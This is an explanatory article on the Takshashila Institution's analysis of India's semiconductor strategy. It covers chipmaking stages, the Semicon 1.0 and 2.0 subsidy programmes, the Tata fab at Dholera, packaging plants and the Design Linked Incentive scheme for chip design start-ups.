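# The Takshashila Institution on India's semiconductor mission and chip policy

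## The Takshashila Institution and India's chip programme

The Takshashila Institution is a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, in southern India. Since about 2020 its researchers have written about semiconductors, the materials from which factories make computer chips, and about how India could win a larger place in the chip industry. They hold that India should build on its strength in chip design and cooperate with partner countries on the rest, and that it should not try to make the whole supply chain at home. The government's plans are broader. In 2021 and 2026 it approved two subsidy programmes for chip factories, packaging plants and design firms, with a combined outlay of just over ₹2 lakh crore. (A crore is ten million and a lakh crore is a trillion, so this is about two trillion rupees.)

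### How companies make a chip

Chip production has three main stages. In *Siliconpolitik*, Pranay Kotasthane (2021) writes that design depends most on skilled engineers, manufacturing on capital, and packaging on labour.

In the design stage, engineers work out the circuit and produce a blueprint. They use electronic design automation (EDA) tools, expensive software that comes mainly from three suppliers operating in the United States: Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, which the German company Siemens owns. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, such as ARM's processor cores, so they don't have to design every part from scratch. A "fabless" company designs and sells chips but pays others to make them.

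Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab, which builds circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon or another semiconductor. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it and uses gases to etch away the unwanted parts, then repeats the process for each layer. This requires a great deal of money, and each new generation of process requires more investment. Kotasthane's example is a $12 billion plant in Arizona that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced in 2020. He expected its process to have fallen behind the cutting edge by the time it opened. Engineers call each generation a node and name it in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes. Fabs still use older nodes, called trailing-edge or mature nodes (roughly 28 nanometres and above), to make chips for cars, power equipment and industrial machines.

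Fabs depend on a few suppliers of machines and materials. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. According to Kotasthane in 2021, Japanese companies met nearly 70% of world demand for etching gas, and two of them, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, together held 57% of the silicon wafer market.

In the last stage of chipmaking, a packaging plant cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, tests them and encloses each one in a housing that connects it to the rest of a device. Indian official documents call such a plant an ATMP (assembly, testing, marking and packaging) or OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) unit. *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Tripathy, Rajput and colleagues, 2021) describes this as high-volume, low-margin work that relies little on technology. That description is now out of date for the upper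 end of the business, where companies combine small chips from several fabs in one package. *Siliconpolitik v2025* (Kotasthane, 2025) counts advanced packaging as strategically important.

Countries have specialised along these lines. In 2018 American companies earned 62% of global fabless revenue, while Taiwan accounted for 73% of contract chipmaking revenue and 54% of outsourced packaging revenue. India's role is mainly in design. It has about a fifth of the world's chip designers, according to Bhandari (2025) in *India's Semiconductor Mission*, but many of them work to specifications that multinational firms set, and India owns little of the resulting intellectual property. According to Kotasthane's 2025 slides, all 25 of the largest fabless companies have design centres in India, but the country has no commercial capacity to fabricate standard silicon chips, apart from small-volume lines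 for research and defence.

### The institution, its authors and their work

The institution dates from 2010, according to Give's charity listing, *The Takshashila Institution*. Nitin Pai, its co-founder and director, writes in *Where I overstate my case, exaggerate my achievements* that the institution's purpose is to champion India's national interest and constitutional values. He says he personally favours individual liberty and free markets, views that are relevant to industrial subsidy.

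*Pay It Forward*, the Takshashila Institution's appeal to its roughly 10,000 alumni, explains that fees do not cover the full cost of its courses and that it depends on donations. The appeal also states that the institution does not tailor research to donors' preferences. Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies lists the institution as a current grantee on its page *The Takshashila Institution*, without giving an amount. Neither page contains a full list of donors, so they do not show whether any chip company is among them.

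The Takshashila Institution's code of conduct, set out in *Welcome to Takshashila*, requires staff to keep personal opinions separate from institutional ones. Tripathy and colleagues accordingly warn that their paper does not necessarily represent Takshashila's policy recommendations. The institution does, however, state its own position on chips through its Siliconpolitik project, which studies how semiconductors are changing the global technology landscape and India's role in it. On the project's page, *Siliconpolitik*, the institution says India should "play a different game" from countries trying to bring the whole supply chain home, and use its advantage in design to occupy strategic points in that chain.

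Kotasthane, the main author, is deputy director of the institution, chairs its programme on high-tech geopolitics and previously worked with two semiconductor companies. Abhiram Manchi, his co-author on a 2023 book, is listed on the project page as a senior engineer at one of the world's largest chip firms. Satya Sahu, a research analyst, trained at the National Law School of India University, and Arjun Gargeyas worked with Kotasthane on trade policy. The project's adjunct specialist, Sanjay Palsamudram, has been a semiconductor engineer and venture capitalist and sits on the boards of several technology companies and venture funds. The group therefore has direct experience of the chip business, but readers may want to consider that some of the people urging India to favour chip design have made careers in or near that field.

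Their writing on chips begins with a June 2020 newspaper article in which Kotasthane and Jan-Peter Kleinhans discussed how Covid-19 had affected the geopolitics of chip supply. In *Siliconpolitik*, published by the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore in April 2021, Kotasthane proposed a semiconductor partnership among the Quad countries (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). In August 2021 Tripathy and colleagues, including Kotasthane, surveyed the strengths and weaknesses of India's chip industry stage by stage. The Takshashila Institution's *An AI Hardware Ecosystem in India* applies the same method to chips for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 Kotasthane and Gargeyas wrote a paper for the Hinrich Foundation on how trade policy could help build the industry.

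The fullest statement is *When the Chips Are Down*, Kotasthane and Manchi's 2023 book, published by Bloomsbury. They explain how chips are made, why the United States and Taiwan became powers in the field and why India fell behind, and they argue for a twenty-year roadmap. They predict that the billions of dollars in current subsidies around the world will probably buy only a slightly more diversified supply chain. In *Semiconductor Geopolitics*, a review in the institution's own journal, Kumar (2024) agreed with that conclusion but found the policy proposals too broad and wanted a more detailed agenda that officials could act on. A second in-house review, the Takshashila Institution's *Will the Chips Get “Up” in India?* (2026), called the chapters disjointed at times and said that events since 2023 warrant a new, longer account of India.

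Shorter pieces have covered some of those events. Sahu and Kotasthane (2024), in *How India is moving fast to becoming semiconductor ‘aatmanirbhar’* (self-reliant), wrote about the government's approval of its first large fab. Kotasthane's slides of December 2025 discuss cooperation between India and Japan.

### Why they call chips "metacritical"

Governments keep lists of critical technologies, and a US list from October 2020 had 20 entries. Kotasthane argues for putting semiconductors ahead of the others because they are "metacritical", meaning that progress in most of the others depends on progress in chips. AI applications, one of his examples, need specialised processors, commonly called AI chips, because they have to move data between processor and memory faster than general-purpose chips allow. Electric and self-driving cars need better processors and sensors, and 5G networks need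 new radio chips and amplifiers.

This technological reason is one of three he gives for securing a supply of chips. Another is geopolitical, because production has so many choke points that a government can hurt a rival by blocking access to one of them. The United States did this when it restricted Chinese companies' access to chipmaking equipment, software and intellectual property. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's chips, so a Chinese attack on the island could cut off much of the global supply.

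The economic reason became visible during the pandemic, when a chip shortage was expected to cost carmakers $60.6 billion in revenue in 2021. Kotasthane regards Covid-19 as only the trigger. For decades companies had cut costs by specialising, which left production concentrated in East Asia and some steps dependent on a single firm. A local crisis or one late shipment could then stop distant factories.

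In the 2021 paper, "meta-critical" refers to the dependence of other technologies on chips. The Siliconpolitik project page later uses it as a heading for all three reasons together. In either sense, the argument shows that India needs dependable access to chips, but not that it must make them. Kotasthane argues from the same facts that national self-sufficiency is unrealistic.

### The government's programme

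Before its current chip effort, India offered incentives for chip factories in 2007 and for electronics manufacturing in 2012, and introduced a national electronics policy in 2019 (Firoz, *India's chip push*, 2026). The current effort began with the programme now known as Semicon 1.0, for which the Cabinet approved ₹76,000 crore, then a little over $10 billion, on 15 December 2021. The Cabinet also created the India Semiconductor Mission (ISM), according to the official announcement, PIB's *Cabinet approves Programme for Development of Semiconductors and Display Manufacturing Ecosystem* (2021). This agency, under the electronics ministry, examines companies' proposals, recommends projects for subsidy and runs the schemes.

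Semicon 1.0 supports fabs for silicon chips, fabs for display screens, packaging plants, and fabs for sensors, silicon photonics and compound semiconductors, according to the India Semiconductor Mission's *About SemiconIndia*. Manufacturers use compound semiconductors, such as gallium nitride (GaN) and silicon carbide, in place of silicon for radar, radio and power chips. A separate scheme, the Design Linked Incentive (DLI), subsidises Indian firms that design chips.

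The Cabinet later changed the terms for factories. Under the new terms, set out in PMIndia's *Cabinet approves modifications in “Programme for Development of Semiconductors and Display Manufacturing”*, the central government offers half the project cost of silicon fabs at any node, display fabs, compound semiconductor plants and packaging plants. For fabs it pays *pari passu*, meaning alongside the company's own spending. State governments can add their own incentives, in most cases only for ISM-approved projects. Kotasthane's 2025 slides list this upfront capital and the cooperation between central and state governments among the programme's differences from earlier attempts. He also credits the government with taking the idea of metacriticality seriously.

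In July 2026 the Cabinet approved a successor, Semicon 2.0, also called ISM 2.0, with an outlay of ₹1,27,500 crore, about two-thirds more than the first programme. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* describes six "pillars":

- design, including reusable circuit blocks as well as whole chips and systems;
- machines and materials, with incentives for companies that make chipmaking equipment, chemicals and gases;
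- more fabs, for silicon, compound semiconductors, display screens and discrete components (single devices such as rectifiers);
- packaging, with an emphasis on the most advanced methods;
- research and development, aimed at nodes more advanced than the 28 to 110 nanometres with which India has started;
- training, which builds on chip design courses at 315 universities and extends to clean-room work and fab construction.

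Machines and materials are the clearest addition, since Semicon 1.0 concentrated on chip plants and design firms. Design comes first on the new list, as the Takshashila researchers would wish, but the announcement gives only a total for the six pillars, not the amount for design. The government describes its approach as "building the complete ecosystem", but a year earlier Bhandari had written for the think tank Carnegie India that India wanted enough capacity at each stage to withstand disruption and had never set out to build every part.

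The Cabinet's announcement also included a tally of what Semicon 1.0 had achieved. The table gives those figures, with one later update.

| Measure | Count in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approved manufacturing units | 12, with investment of over ₹1.64 lakh crore |
| Packaging plants among them | 9 |
| Fabs among them | 3 (one silicon, one silicon carbide, one GaN display) |
| Units in commercial production | 3 (5 by 17 September 2026) |
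| Design projects approved for funding | 24 |
| First silicon fab due to open | 2028 |

The investment figure is larger than the programme's outlay because it includes the companies' own money, but the 12 units must still account for much of the budget. A subsidy of half the ₹1.64 lakh crore would be ₹82,000 crore, more than Semicon 1.0's entire budget, although the actual subsidy depends on which costs the government accepts as eligible.

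The first three units to reach commercial production belong to Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi. Rakesh Kumar (2026) reported in *PM Modi inaugurates commercial production at CDIL, Suchi Semicon units* that Prime Minister Narendra Modi inaugurated production at two more on 17 September 2026, CDIL in Mohali and Suchi Semicon in Surat. That brought the total to five of the 12 units, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). All five are packaging plants, so the "India-made chips" in that headline come from the last stage of manufacture. None come from the large silicon fab that Tata Electronics is building with Taiwan's Powerchip at Dholera, in Gujarat.

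Semicon 2.0 has barely started. On the day of the two inaugurations, the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced investment commitments of $12 billion under the new programme. Sahoo (2026) notes that he named no companies and that their boards and shareholders had yet to agree. The government had opened the programme's application portal by early November, according to the Malayalam-language daily Mathrubhumi (2026). The same news report covers 12 newly approved projects worth ₹7,503 crore, but these fall under a separate scheme for electronic components and do not add to the ISM's total.

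## Factory subsidies and which plants India should back

Most of the money in India's chip programme goes to factories. Kotasthane accepts the strategic case for some fabs in India, but his advice on which plants to subsidise has changed since 2021.

### The case against self-sufficiency

In 2020 and 2021, the United States, Japan and India were planning or offering incentives for domestic electronics or chip production. Kotasthane thought such schemes might produce a few national champions but would not make any country self-sufficient. His first reason is that fabs go out of date. Moving a fab to the next node takes another large investment, so a plant that is profitable today may not be in three or four years. A handful of companies and states, mostly in East Asia, took on this cost, which allowed thousands of fabless firms around the world to avoid it. A country that wants its own fabs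 has to keep spending public money that it could use elsewhere.

His second reason is that fabrication is only one stage of production. A country also needs a strong research base, competitive packaging plants and companies that build products around the chips. Even Intel, which then made most of the chips it designed, relied on 450 supplier factories and 16,000 suppliers around the world. The United States, despite its wealth, has struggled to bring back production of memory chips and printed circuit boards because making them there is no longer profitable.

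Kotasthane proposes two goals in place of self-sufficiency. The main one is redundancy, meaning enough production in enough places that an adversary (he has China in mind) cannot dominate the supply chain. The secondary one is enough expertise in every part of the chain to outpace that adversary and even constrain it. He argues that neither goal requires a country to make everything itself, and that countries can reach them only by cooperating.

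Kotasthane's secondary goal is for the Quad countries to hold "expertise in all parts" between them. This goal is harder to separate from the policy he criticises, since a minister could cite the phrase to justify subsidising every stage. But sharing the expertise would let India leave etching gas to Japan, for example, and concentrate on what it does well.

### What became of the Arizona plant

Kotasthane cited TSMC's Arizona fab, which was due to start making 5-nanometre chips in 2024, as a plant that newer processes would overtake before it opened. TSMC could not find enough skilled staff to install its equipment and, Fortune (2024) reported, put off full production until 2025. But volume production began in late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix, using a 4-nanometre process. The yield, or share of chips that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Kotasthane was right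 that newer processes would overtake the plant, since TSMC was already making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan when production began in Arizona.

He was also right that keeping up would take much more money. TSMC expects to begin 3-nanometre production at a second Arizona fab in 2027. In July 2026 it announced at least four more plants there. Fortune (2026) reports that they will make chips at 2 nanometres and below. They would cost $100 billion and bring the total planned investment in the site to $265 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC boosts Arizona fab investment by $100B after strong second quarter* (2026).

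Kotasthane's argument about who pays fits Arizona less well. TSMC has chosen to keep investing there, so a government does not necessarily have to fund every upgrade in full. But the circumstances were unusual, because the latest pledge followed a trade deal in which the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15% in return for $250 billion of planned investment. Tom's Hardware notes that the pledge depends on demand and has no schedule. Even if TSMC builds everything it has announced, only about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona. That would give the United States the redundancy he recommends, but not self-sufficiency.

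### Why India's earlier attempts failed

India tried several times to attract a fab before Semicon 1.0. Tripathy and colleagues blame the failures on policies that prioritised leading-edge nodes, for which richer countries could offer more support. They put the cost of a 5-nanometre production line at about $5.4 billion and estimate that building one and bringing it to full capacity takes two to three and a half years. Even with a subsidy, they say, such a fab would need at least ten years to break even, by which time its technology might be obsolete.

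They also mention other causes, including high costs and an uncertain investment climate. Some companies withdrew their applications to an earlier scheme, which covered 20% to 25% of capital spending, because of delays and uncertainty over policy.

In a 2023 review for Deccan Herald, the engineer Arun Mampazhy found that the first applicants under Semicon 1.0 had trouble showing they had the right to use a process already in mass production, which the policy required. IGSS Ventures was reportedly switching from 28 nanometres back to 65, and its stated technology partner ran only a research fab. Vedanta and Foxconn said they had access to a 40-nanometre process, but Mampazhy could not tell where it came from. A third group, ISMC, was waiting for Intel to finish buying Tower, ISMC's technology provider. Bhandari confirms that the group's $3 billion plan did not go ahead.

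IGSS and Vedanta-Foxconn proposed only mature nodes, so avoiding the leading edge was not enough to make a fab feasible. The government has approved only one silicon fab, from Tata Electronics, whose partner Powerchip has working technology. Tata Group says Powerchip gives Tata Electronics access to processes from 28 to 110 nanometres.

### What one fab costs the public

The fab scheme of December 2021 subsidised newer nodes more heavily, offering up to 50% of project cost at 28 nanometres or below, 40% from 28 to 45 nanometres and 30% from 45 to 65. In the Takshashila Institution's *Assessing GoI’s Four Schemes for Building a Semiconductor Ecosystem*, Kotasthane welcomed the inclusion of older nodes. He also welcomed the promise of money upfront, because earlier applicants had objected to waiting for reimbursement. In September 2022 the government replaced the three rates with a flat 50%.

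Tata's fab at Dholera will cost ₹91,526 crore and have a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, according to DQIndia's *ISM, Tata Electronics, and Tata Semiconductor Manufacturing sign FSA for semiconductor fab*. IANS's *Fiscal support pact key step towards Rs 91,000 crore semiconductor project* gives the same capacity and reports that the union government has committed 50% of eligible costs. Gujarat's policy adds 40% of what the union pays, Bhandari writes. That comes to 20% of the project cost, the figure Mampazhy also uses.

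| Who pays | Share of cost | Amount if the whole cost is eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Union government | 50% | ₹45,763 crore |
| Gujarat government | 20% | ₹18,305 crore |
| Tata and its investors | 30% | ₹27,458 crore |
| Total | 100% | ₹91,526 crore |

The two government amounts are upper limits, because some costs may not be eligible. At the limit, this one fab would take 60% of Semicon 1.0's ₹76,000 crore. If only 80% of the cost were eligible, it would still take 48%. Gujarat's contribution is separate from that budget.

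The fab could take more than half of the programme's budget, but Kotasthane estimates in his December 2025 slides that it will meet less than 10% of India's demand for chips. By comparison, the design projects approved by September 2025 had a total cost of about ₹700 crore.

Some critics would not subsidise a fab at all. On his site Swaminomics, the columnist Swaminathan Aiyar argues that India has no comparative advantage in fabs, which is why it needs to offer a 50% subsidy. He would import wafers and process them in India, which he expects to create far more jobs for the same investment. He calls Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, the policy's most vocal opponent.

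Bhandari is much more favourable and thinks the programme is going well, "without major hiccups". He doubts that subsidies alone decide where companies build. Uttar Pradesh lets total incentives reach 100% of a project's eligible cost, but it had not attracted any major semiconductor firm when he wrote in August 2025.

Kotasthane's position lies between these views. In the Takshashila Institution post, he said the strategic need for fabs was clear, but warned that two or three would not meet India's needs and that companies would keep importing chips. His question is therefore which fabs to support and how to keep them in business.

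### From mature nodes to a warning of a glut

In 2021 Tripathy and colleagues saw India's best opportunity in trailing-edge and speciality fabs. Many of the chips in phones, cars, medical equipment and connected devices are made with processes older than 90 nanometres. Established chipmakers might also want to move their older production lines to a cheaper country. Among speciality fabs, Tripathy and colleagues favoured those for gallium nitride (GaN), which need less capital and can supply 5G networks.

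The paper noted that China was expanding fast at mature nodes, and treated this partly as an opening for India because other countries were nervous about depending on Chinese supply. By December 2025 Kotasthane was more worried about the effect on prices and sales. In his slides he warns that mature nodes are highly likely to face overcapacity and a "China shock", a flood of cheap Chinese output. He puts the number of new fabs due by 2030 at 107, with 91 already in progress, and attributes the construction more to national security concerns than to market demand. He expects demand for advanced nodes to hold up.

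This is a forecast, and the slides do not show how many of the 107 fabs will use mature nodes. But it matters a great deal for Dholera, where Tata chose the range of nodes that the 2021 paper recommended and plans to open its fab in 2028, when much of the new capacity may also be in production. A fab has large fixed costs however few wafers it sells, so a glut would hurt it through both lower prices and idle machines.

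The slides list several remedies:

- **Anchor customers.** A large buyer, such as a carmaker or electronics company, commits to regular orders so that the fab has some assured revenue.
- **Trusted foundry accreditation.** The government certifies that a fab is secure enough to make chips for defence and other sensitive uses. A cheaper foreign fab without the certificate could not easily compete for that work.
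- **A buyer of first resort.** The state, particularly the armed forces, buys from a new plant before private customers are ready to rely on it. Long-term contracts then give the plant a reason to invest.

Kotasthane applies accreditation to both mature-node and GaN fabs, but he proposes the state as first buyer specifically for defence chips. GaN is used in advanced military radars and electronic warfare, and he considers compound semiconductors such as GaN more important for defence than cutting-edge silicon. State purchases could provide much of the demand that a small GaN fab needs. They are much less likely to fill a 50,000-wafer-a-month silicon plant like Dholera, which will probably need large commercial customers.

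If Indian chips cost more than imports, these remedies make buyers or taxpayers cover the difference, on top of the original subsidy. Kotasthane warned in 2021 that the logic of self-reliance could lead the government to raise trade barriers that help a few companies and hurt the wider market. Rules that force companies to buy from a local fab could have a similar effect.

India has some experience with compound semiconductors. Tripathy and colleagues list a state-owned gallium arsenide centre in Hyderabad and a government-backed GaN facility at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. The two compound semiconductor fabs approved under Semicon 1.0 are for silicon carbide and GaN displays, so the commercial programme does not yet cover GaN radar chips, the niche Kotasthane describes.

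### Packaging came first

In 2021, Tripathy and colleagues were doubtful about chip packaging in India. Most packaging plants have close links to fabs, and India had no commercial fab to supply them. A packaging company would have to import finished wafers and often export the packaged chips, because India also had too few device makers. They expected research to replace cheap labour as the main advantage in packaging, which left India only a small window of opportunity. They also warned of competition from Vietnam and of cheap Chinese services.

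The industry has nevertheless developed in that order. Micron began commercial production on 28 February 2026, Kaynes on 31 March and CG Power on 4 July, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Semicon 2.0 to target 7nm-3nm chip technologies and train 100,000 design engineers*. Two more packaging plants opened in September. Two days later, Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026) reported the electronics minister's estimate that the first large silicon fab would likely produce its first wafer in 2028. Stephen Ezell, an American technology policy analyst, had come closer to predicting this. The Federal's *Semiconductor push* quotes his February 2024 forecast that India could have as many as five packaging plants within five years, along with fabs at 28 nanometres or above.

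The openings show that companies will package chips in India without a local fab if the government pays up to half the cost of the plant. It is too early to tell whether the 2021 paper was wrong about running costs, because none of the five plants has been in commercial production for a full year.

Opinions also differ on how much India gains from packaging chips. An article in The Hindu (2023) accepted packaging as a relatively easy way to prepare for a fab but saw little value in it for chipmaking itself. Policy Circle's *India Semiconductor Mission enters the production phase* argues more strongly for packaging, saying that the plants create supplier networks, trained workers and experience of running projects.

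Kotasthane now goes further and describes packaging as a source of leverage. His reasoning depends on chiplets, the small chips that go into an advanced package. A company could join a 3-nanometre AI chip to a 22-nanometre chip that handles data connections and a 65-nanometre power chip, each made in a different fab. As it gets harder to improve chips by shrinking them, more of the improvement comes from combining them well. A country that does this better than others has something its partners need. Conventional packaging gives India less bargaining power because customers can get it elsewhere.

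### The new rates under Semicon 2.0

The government published the detailed rules of Semicon 2.0 on 31 August 2026. Kotasthane (2026) reviewed them the same day in *Semicon 2.0 Gets the Big Things Right* and found the programme more coherent than its predecessor. The new programme pays a smaller share of the cost of each kind of plant.

| Type of plant | Semicon 1.0, after September 2022 | Semicon 2.0 |
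|---|---|---|
| Silicon fab | 50% | 40% |
| Display fab | Up to 50% | 35% |
| Compound semiconductor fab | 50% | 35% |
| Advanced packaging | 50% | 35% |
| Conventional packaging | 50% | 25% |

The higher rate for advanced packaging matches Kotasthane's priorities, and he calls the distinction excellent. But he worries that the minimum investment of ₹1,000 crore, up from ₹50 crore in the 2021 scheme, will exclude medium-sized Indian testing firms.

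He still doubts that India should subsidise display fabs. In 2021 he pointed out that display panels had not run short during the pandemic, that Japan and South Korea also made them, and that Indian plants would still import their materials. He estimated that supporting one fab would cost ₹12,000 crore. In 2026 he again could not see why display fabs were strategic, but said the time for asking had passed because industrial policy had become the default.

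Semicon 2.0 also pays 30% of capital costs for companies that make chipmaking equipment and materials. Kotasthane calls this arguably the most critical addition, because he thinks a fab cannot compete globally without a local supply of very pure materials. This is hard to reconcile with his 2021 paper, which recommended relying on partners' strengths instead of duplicating them. Some materials may be worth making near a fab, but he doesn't say which ones India should leave to Japan.

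The government also wants more fabs. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the electronics ministry, said in July that fabs and packaging plants would remain central, and Yadav (2026), in *India's Semiconductor Mission 2.0*, reports a plan for four to five new fabs. The budget could not pay for that many on the scale of Tata's Dholera fab. At a 40% subsidy, a fab of the same cost would receive up to ₹36,610 crore, so four would need about ₹1,46,000 crore, more than the ₹1,27,500 crore available for all six pillars. A silicon fab with the minimum permitted investment of ₹20,000 crore would receive ₹8,000 crore, so the plan is affordable only if most of the new fabs are much smaller or cheaper than Tata's.

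The targets in a government roadmap would be difficult to meet with so few large plants. *Future of India’s Semiconductor Industry*, published in May 2026 by NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, proposes that India make 15% to 25% of the chips it needs by 2030 and 35% to 50% by 2035. Dholera alone would fall short of even 15% if Kotasthane's estimate is right, and NITI Aayog expects demand to grow by 19% a year.

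The roadmap's advice on what to build is close to the Takshashila researchers' views. It puts mature nodes and compound semiconductors first, aims to make India one of the world's top three packaging locations, and advises against chasing the leaders in advanced fabrication. But it keeps "manufacturing every chip at home" as the long-term goal, which Kotasthane considers unrealistic.

A shortage of workers could hold India back even if the money is available. Kotasthane's 2025 slides call the global shortage of fab engineers and experienced technicians the biggest bottleneck for every country's chip plans. According to ThePrint's *Why India's manufacturing-first approach to semiconductors is unsustainable*, India could be short of nearly 300,000 semiconductor professionals by 2027. The article draws on an essay in which the Centre for Technology, Innovation and Economic Research advises some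 states to specialise in design, research or training instead of competing for fabs. Semicon 2.0 covers up to 75% of the cost of training projects, including the running costs of laboratories, which Kotasthane calls a major victory.

His main concern is whether the ISM can manage it all. The agency now handles ten categories of support, and every manufacturing project, whatever its size, needs Cabinet approval.

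## Support for chip design

The Takshashila researchers put design first because India already has about a fifth of the world's chip designers and hosts design centres for the 25 largest fabless companies. Kotasthane thinks the usual statistics understate India's contribution because they credit work to the country where a company is headquartered.

Design also needs much less capital than manufacturing. Krishnan of the electronics ministry said in The Pioneer's *Semicon 2.0 equity incentives to boost AI chip investment* (2026) that a high-end chip costs ₹1,000 crore or more to design. The smallest silicon fab that qualifies for a subsidy costs ₹20,000 crore. Yet design contributes up to half the value added in a chip, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Design Linked Incentive Scheme* (2026).

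### Many engineers, few Indian products

Many of India's chip engineers work for design services companies, which do design work for other firms and don't own the result. In 2021 the electronics ministry, MeitY, estimated that all Indian-owned chip design companies together earned less than ₹150 crore a year. Manchi and Kotasthane's 2023 book gives an upper limit of about ₹415 crore, which is still very small for a country with so many designers.

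In his Takshashila Institution review of the government's 2021 schemes, Kotasthane also gave a security reason for wanting more Indian-owned designs. If an American company designs a chip in Bengaluru, the US government can still forbid it to sell that chip to an Indian customer.

Tripathy and colleagues blame the shortage of Indian products on the high cost of licensed designs, weak research and a lack of start-up capital. A new company has to pay for EDA tools and licensed circuit blocks long before it can sell anything. Manchi and Kotasthane write that a chip takes at least three years to reach the market, so investors prefer software. Chip companies that do attract investors often raise the money abroad, which later made some of them ineligible for government support.

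### How the Design Linked Incentive works

The government tried to address these problems with the Design Linked Incentive (DLI), which had a budget of about ₹1,000 crore, or 1.3% of Semicon 1.0. MeitY's *Design Linked Incentive (DLI) Scheme* (2021) set targets of supporting 100 Indian companies over five years and helping at least 20 of them reach a turnover of more than ₹1,500 crore. That figure appears to apply to each company, in which case each of the 20 would have to earn ten times what the ministry thought the whole sector was earning.

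To qualify, a company must be more than 50% owned by Indian citizens who live in India, either directly or through Indian companies that they own and control. It must keep that status for three years after claiming an incentive. Detailed rules followed in MeitY's *Guidelines for Design Linked Incentive (DLI) Scheme* (2021). They provide three kinds of support:

- Start-ups and other small firms can use EDA software and a library of reusable circuit blocks remotely. They can also claim up to ₹30 lakh (₹3 million) for testing and for prototypes made on a shared wafer, where several designs split the cost of one production run.
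- The product incentive reimburses start-ups and small firms for up to half the cost of developing a chip, with a limit of ₹15 crore per application. Eligible costs include salaries, equipment, software licences, patents, field trials and prototypes.
- The deployment incentive pays a percentage of net sales once the chip is in use in electronic products. The rate is 6% for two years, 5% for two years and 4% in the fifth, with a limit of ₹30 crore per application. Larger Indian companies can claim this incentive too.

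The ministry chose the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), one of its research bodies, to run the scheme. C-DAC assessed the applications, paid the incentives and provided the shared tools.

### What a start-up would receive

Suppose a start-up sells ₹20 crore of its own chips every year for five years.

| Year | Rate | Deployment incentive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | ₹1.2 crore |
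| 2 | 6% | ₹1.2 crore |
| 3 | 5% | ₹1.0 crore |
| 4 | 5% | ₹1.0 crore |
| 5 | 4% | ₹0.8 crore |
| Total | | ₹5.2 crore |

It would need sales of about ₹115 crore a year to reach the ₹30 crore limit. If it had also spent ₹30 crore on developing the chip, it could claim the full product incentive of ₹15 crore, for a total of ₹20.2 crore.

In return, the start-up has to limit its foreign investment. Electronics minister Vaishnaw said in Prokerala's *Foundation of semiconductor industry laid in India* (2026) that about 20 start-ups in the programme had raised around ₹800 crore from venture capital funds, an average of ₹40 crore each. If foreign investors already owned 45% of a start-up and a foreign fund offered ₹40 crore for new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged company, accepting would raise the foreign share to 56%. The start-up would have to refuse the ₹40 crore to remain eligible for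 at most ₹20.2 crore of support.

The two sums are not equivalent, because the founders give up shares for the investment but not for the subsidy. They may find an Indian investor instead. But if the company claims the deployment incentive every year, the limit could last for about eight years from the first sales, which is a long time for a business that may need several rounds of funding.

### The case for changing the scheme

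In his first review, Kotasthane welcomed the shared EDA tools and the plan to support up to 100 companies, which made it harder for a few large firms to capture the scheme. But he feared that the product incentive, which was for designs ready for volume production, would favour safe companies over start-ups with riskier ideas. He also pointed out that the scheme left out design services companies, and doubted that C-DAC could act as a regulator.

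Companies were slow to join the DLI scheme. Takshashila Institution's *India's Semiconductor Push should Focus on Revamping the DLI Scheme* described the response as underwhelming after six months. In January 2024, when the government had approved only seven start-ups, Sahu and Kotasthane called for a thorough revision of the scheme in *The need to overhaul a semiconductor scheme*, published in The Hindu.

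They criticised the limit on foreign capital, which shut out companies that had raised money abroad. Kotasthane would prefer to fund any company registered in India, whoever owns it. He expects design skills to develop first and Indian-owned designs to follow.

Sahu and Kotasthane also saw a conflict of interest in C-DAC's role. C-DAC develops its own VEGA processors, so it was assessing applications from possible competitors. One company in the scheme, InCore, sells processor designs, while another, Aheesa, is building a broadband chip around VEGA. Sahu and Kotasthane pointed to Karnataka's fabless accelerator, a state-backed programme for young chip design companies, as a model for supporting start-ups.

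### Should foreign companies be able to buy the designs?

The ownership limit is meant to keep foreign companies from buying chip designs that Indian taxpayers paid to develop. Kotasthane himself calls the government's reluctance to fund foreign-controlled firms understandable.

He nevertheless counts one such purchase as a success. In 2022 the Japanese chipmaker Renesas bought Steradian Semiconductors, an Indian start-up that had developed a 4D imaging radar. Investors fund start-ups partly because they hope to sell their shares at a profit, so a sale like this makes it easier for the next Indian chip company to raise money, and a rule that delays such sales makes it harder.

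But the sale put Steradian's technology under the control of a company that has to obey Japanese export rules. Japan is a friendly country, but this is still the risk Kotasthane described in 2021. His argument for dropping the limit is stronger for ordinary commercial chips, which India could buy from several countries, than for defence and telecoms chips, where a foreign government might have reason to block a sale. Radar chips can belong to either group. Another start-up in the scheme, Aagyavision, is designing radar chips whose uses include detecting drones.

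### Results up to 2026

The government had approved 12 projects by September 2024, 17 by February 2025 and 24 by January 2026. The total was still 24 in July 2026, five months before the end of the original five-year period. By January 2026 the companies had sent 16 designs to fabs, a step called tape-out, and six chips had come back from production. The Press Information Bureau also counts ten patent filings and more than 140 reusable circuit blocks.

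Netrasemi, for example, has taped out an AI chip for surveillance cameras using a 12-nanometre process. Vervesemi has produced pilot batches of two chips that control motors in household appliances and electric vehicles. PMIndia indicates that the companies had not reached the deployment stage in July 2026, so the sales incentive can have paid them little or nothing so far.

The shared software has reached many more companies: 105 start-ups and small firms had access by July 2026. This supports Kotasthane's early view that the cost of EDA tools was a major barrier. The ₹800 crore of venture capital suggests that the ownership limit did not deter all investors. Vaishnaw did not say how much of the money came from abroad or how much the companies would have raised without the scheme.

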